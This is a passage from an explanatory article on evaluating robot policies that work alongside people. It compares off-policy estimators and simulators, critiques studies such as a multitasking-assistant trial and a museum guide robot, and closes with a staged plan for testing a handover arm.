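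*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le et al., 2019) compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, none of which contained a person, and found no clear winner. Fitted Q evaluation did best when data were limited. Hybrid methods related to the doubly robust one did much better than direct value estimates when the state left out relevant information, as it does when a robot cannot observe what a person intends. Every method did worse when runs were long or when the policy being evaluated differed greatly from the one that collected the data.

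Importance sampling also needs the probability of each action recorded in a human-robot log. These probabilities are known if the robot chose at random, as in the checkers study, but a teleoperator's have to be estimated. Voloshin and colleagues found that poor estimates made weighted methods worse than simple value estimates. Jiang and Li warn that importance sampling and doubly robust estimates are unbiased only if the policy was trained on different data from that used to evaluate it. With a log of only five or ten people, setting some aside for evaluation substantially reduces the data left for training.

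### What the estimates assume about people

All three methods treat the recorded human responses as fixed. The policy that chooses medium 90% of the time has an expected return of 7.8 at the plant that supplied the log. At the second plant, where medium handovers return 3, its expected return is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3, but the estimate from the first plant's log would still be 7.8.

People may also change because of the robot, as the simulated residents did when household robots began acting on their predictions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem using the example of a robot that wears out. Walking through a daily task gives a return of 8 and running gives 10, but running damages the motors and lowers later returns for both. If the log comes mostly from days of running, it also shows declining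 returns for walking, although they would stay steady for a robot that always walked. The workers tired by weeks of medium-speed handovers produced the same pattern.

Their method, OPEN, estimates how well the new policy would have done in each past period. It then estimates how that figure would change if the new policy were deployed, and projects the trend forward. This requires a log that covers the new policy's actions, and it assumes that "the way changes happen is fixed". For workers, this means they would have to keep tiring in the same way in response to the same handovers. Chandak and colleagues point out that a useful forecast may be impossible if people can change in arbitrary ways.

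### From a lunar lander to a multitasking console

Singh and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to choose the inputs and reward for a policy meant to help people. They first tested this on Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft game in which they could run each policy and measure its true return.

| Policy | True return | Importance sampling | Fitted Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −154 | 53.4 | 9,226 |
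| Trained online, average | −113 | 59.4 | 9,237 |
| Trained online, best | 139 | 63.0 | 9,245 |
| Trained offline, worst | −211 | 59.5 | 9,229 |
| Trained offline, average | −9 | 65.1 | 9,241 |
| Trained offline, best | 119 | 67.6 | 9,247 |

Both methods rank the table's top three policies above its bottom three. Fitted Q evaluation misorders two of the 15 possible pairs, ranking the best offline policy above the best online one and the worst offline policy above the random one. Importance sampling misorders four pairs and ranks the average offline policy, with a true return of −9, above the best online policy, with 139.

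The policy with the highest estimate was only 20 points worse than the best policy here, but the estimates could not be used to judge whether a policy was fit to run. Fitted Q evaluation estimated a return of 9,245 for a policy whose actual return was 139, and more than 9,200 for each of the four policies with negative returns.

Fitted Q evaluation also ranked three sets of inputs correctly. Policies earned 231 with the game's original inputs, 94 when the researchers added two channels of noise, and −15 without the lander's position. The test of reward selection was much weaker. The researchers looked for the reward that best separated good policies from bad ones, but the average differences they report for Lunar Lander are around 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a computer's rounding error.

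Singh and colleagues then applied the method to their recordings of nine people using MATB-II, a NASA simulator in which one person does four jobs at once: tracking a target with a joystick, watching gauges and lights, keeping fuel tanks at the right level and answering radio calls. The policy with the most inputs had an estimate of 58.5 million, only 2.4% above that of a random policy. They chose a slightly smaller set of inputs, which combined task data with physiological measurements such as heart rate. They also chose a reward that combined bonuses and penalties, although a reward with bonuses alone had done slightly better on their stated criterion, the difference in average returns.

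Nineteen new participants then each did two 52.5-minute sessions in random order. In one, they worked with a rule-based assistant, which took over a task when the person seemed overloaded. In the other, they worked with either the offline-trained policy or a version of it that kept learning during the session. The reported averages imply that nine people used the offline policy and ten used the version that kept learning.

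| Measure | Rule-based | Offline-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error, pixels | 26.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Failures, system monitoring | 19.5% | 15.6% | 26.6% |
| Failures, resource management | 5.4% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Failures, communications | 24.4% | 25.5% | 18.1% |
| Trust during the session, out of 5 | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| Effort during the session, out of 5 | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |

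The offline policy did best at tracking and system monitoring, but people working with it failed at resource management nearly twice as often as they did with the simple rules. Singh and colleagues suggest that the learned policies neglected the fuel tanks under pressure because the tanks need steady attention over a long time. Fine-tuning helped with radio calls but made monitoring worse.

The significance tests are hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues describe the difference in monitoring failures between the offline policy and the rule-based assistant as not significant, yet report p < 0.05 for it (U = 126.5). They also report p < 0.05 for the offline policy's advantage over the fine-tuned one in monitoring failures (U = 64), and for the rule-based assistant's advantage over both learned policies in resource management (U = 60 and 61.5).

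These figures do not fit the group sizes. U is the number of pairs, each with one person from each group, in which a given group has the higher value. Nine and ten people make 90 pairs, and a two-sided test is significant at the 5% level only if U is at most 20 or at least 70, so 64 would not be significant. With nine and 19 people, the limits are 45 and 126. If each person contributed one value, the 60 for resource management would not be significant, but the 126.5 dismissed in the text would be, narrowly.

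Trust also depended on when the researchers asked about it. During the sessions, people trusted the offline policy most. In questionnaires afterwards, those who had used the fine-tuned policy rated its reliability 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for the rules and 3.1 for the offline policy. The fine-tuned policy got the highest rating even though it had the most monitoring failures.

The study is one of the few to test an offline-trained policy with new people. It tested only the chosen design, so the results cannot show whether the inputs and rewards rejected through off-policy evaluation would have worked better. The "robot teammate" was a program on a desktop computer that could take over a task on the screen but could not hit anyone, and a missed gauge had no consequences outside the simulation.

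### A museum guide that learned from its visitors

A robot called Lindsey has guided visitors around an archaeology museum in Lincoln, England, since 2019. It gave more than 2,300 tours in its first 103 days of operation, but visitors completed only about 18% of them. In *Learning on the Job*, Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) let the robot change the order of the exhibits and decide when to give a longer description, a choice it had previously left to the visitor.

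The training began with a log and continued online. The researchers used thousands of earlier tours to estimate how visitors respond to the robot's actions. Then, for eight weeks from December 2021, the robot updated its policy after every tour. Its algorithm is the reverse of pessimism, because it adds a bonus to the value of actions that the data rarely contain:

bonus = √(1/N + (H − h)/(20N)).

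N is the number of times the robot has taken the action in that state at that step, and H − h is the number of steps left. With ten steps left, an action tried once gets a bonus of 1.22, and one tried a hundred times gets 0.12. Since no single reward exceeds 1, the bonus strongly favours rarely tried actions at first. Trying such actions is tolerable when the worst result is a dull tour, and the robot also had bumpers and emergency stop buttons.

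Visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour during the eight weeks than before, and the share of completed tours rose by about 30%. The researchers then restored the old policy for two weeks, and both figures returned to roughly their earlier levels, which makes a general change in visitors after the pandemic a less likely explanation. But the robot did not alternate between policies at random, two weeks is a short comparison, and some of the gain could have come from no longer asking visitors whether they wanted to hear more.

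The reward was engagement, which a neural network estimated from the robot's camera on a scale from 0 to 1. During the learning period, average engagement fell. Del Duchetto and Hanheide think face masks may have confused the network. But engagement was higher again in the two weeks with the old policy, so masks explain the drop only if fewer visitors wore them by then. Engagement may also have fallen because the reward favoured long tours over interesting ones. Each action added its engagement score to the total, so six actions at 0.5 gave 3, while three at 0.8 gave only 2.4.

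### Whether the reward matches what people report

A policy can score well on a programmed reward and still disappoint its users. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, compared programmed rewards with human outcomes in two settings. In the first, a learned policy adjusted the strength of brain stimulation for four people with Parkinson's disease, within limits set by doctors. The reward penalised battery use and a brain signal linked to the disease. The human outcome combined measurements of hand speed and tremor with the patient's satisfaction.

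Across six policies per patient, the correlation between reward and outcome ranged from −0.28 to −0.60. The researchers say the correlation is negative because the reward consists only of penalties, but using penalties does not by itself reverse a correlation. Unless they correlated the size of the penalties with the outcome, policies with higher rewards tended to leave patients worse off. In the second setting, a tutoring program used by 1,288 students, the reward for correct answers was almost unrelated to improvement between two exams.

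Gao and colleagues therefore estimate the human outcome directly. People usually give one rating at the end of a session, so a neural network divides it into a reward for each step. The rewards must add up to the rating after discounting, and similar situations should get similar rewards. Any off-policy estimator can then use them. For the tutoring program, the researchers trained on four years of data and predicted the results of four new policies in the fifth year. With importance sampling, the average error fell from at least 0.70 to 0.57, and the rank correlation with the true results rose from at most 0.47 to 0.80. But the choice of policy did not improve. The top-ranked policy fell short of the best one by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.36 for the simpler approaches.

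Any bias in how people gave their ratings also biases the estimate. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people sorted crates in virtual reality while a humanoid robot carried the crates around them. Some participants could rate the robot's distance whenever they liked, while the program asked the others for a rating after every third delivery. Prompted participants gave about nine ratings each and the others about five, and 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones.

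The ratings people volunteered matched their later reports of feeling safe much better than prompted ratings did. The prompts appeared just after a successful delivery, when the uncomfortable moment might have passed, and covered only whether the distance was "sufficient". A log of prompted ratings could therefore show workers as content when they felt unsafe. Of the 20 earlier studies of robots learning from human feedback that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, only one measured perceived safety and only one measured trust.

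### Simulated people and what they react to

A simulator allows closed-loop evaluation, in which the robot's actions affect what happens next. How much this reveals about a policy depends on how the simulated person reacts. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023) provides eight tasks, including handovers and joint lifting, built around recordings of real human movement. During a handover, the simulated person follows a recording up to the point of waiting for the robot, then sways slightly until the robot has completed its part and the recording continues. The person never flinches, grabs early or walks off, so the simulation doesn't test how a policy handles those reactions.

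The simulator also includes a safety filter that stops the robot before a possible collision or, for handovers, slows it to 5 millimetres per second before contact. Algorithms trained in the simulator mastered reaching and succeeded nearly 100% of the time at picking up and placing objects, but did less well at taking an object from a person or stacking blocks with one. To check for overfitting, Thumm and colleagues trained on seven recordings of people lifting a board and tested on two others. Performance was only slightly lower, which suggests that the policies can handle new movements within the same script. The test gives little evidence of how they would handle people who depart from the script because of the robot.

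*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates less cooperative people. In its 13 tasks, a simulated person instructs the robot, works with it or disrupts it. The best of three imitation-trained policies succeeded 53% of the time with an instructor, 50% with a collaborator and 10% with an intruder. Policies often continued with their original plan after the intruder interfered. The intruder moves the same way for every policy, which makes the comparison fair, but it therefore doesn't back away from an aggressive robot or take advantage of a timid one. Liu and colleagues state that the benchmark should not count as a real-world safety evaluation. Adding its simulated data to training raised successes on a real arm from 3 to 13 out of 30.

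### From log to supervised trial

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also orders robot tests from logged data through simulation to real use, and shows that some measures predict real success much better than others. In one comparison of six robot policies, how closely each policy matched recorded actions had an average correlation of 0.31 with real success, while results from a simulator built to look like the real scene reached 0.92. In another, a method based on Q-values ranked 15 grasping policies almost perfectly from logged data. Neither comparison involved interaction with people.

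For the handover arm, the stages could look like this.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Actions with little data, large errors in value estimates, poor results for recorded groups of workers | Responses to actions nobody recorded, or changes caused by the new policy |
| Simulation | Growing errors, deadlocks between policy and safety filter, collisions under a range of assumed responses | Reactions the designer did not model, discomfort, loss of trust |
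| Supervised trial | Real reactions, comfort, early signs of adaptation | Rare injuries, people unlike the participants, effects that take months |

When testing a policy on logged data, engineers should hold out all the data from some people instead of random rows, so that they evaluate the policy on workers it did not learn from. They can also compare estimates of the policy's return. If importance sampling gives 4 and fitted Q evaluation gives 9, at least one is badly wrong, and engineers should find out why before moving the policy to the next stage of testing. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both methods use the same recorded responses. Engineers can therefore reject a policy based on logs alone, but they need other evidence before letting it work beside people.

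Simulation tests should run the policy with the safety filter it will have in deployment, and with simulated workers who behave differently from those in the log. Some should pull back, some should reach early and some should ignore the arm. If the simulator only copies the recorded workers, the test will only repeat what the log already shows.

The trial can start with trained adults, low speeds, an emergency stop and a supervisor whose only task is to watch the trial. Each participant should work with both the old and new policies, in random order and over several sessions, which would avoid the main weakness of the museum comparison. Participants need a way to report discomfort as soon as they feel it, as well as a questionnaire at the end.

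A small trial can miss the people most at risk, even if each participant completes many handovers. If one worker in ten reacts dangerously, a random group of five has a 59% chance of including none of them.

Engineers should also decide in advance when to stop the trial. If the true contact rate is 2%, two or more contacts in the first 20 handovers would happen only about 6% of the time, so two contacts would be a good reason to halt and investigate. If the trial continues, engineers can use its log of people responding to the new policy to evaluate the next version. If that version changes only a few actions, its importance weights will stay close to 1.
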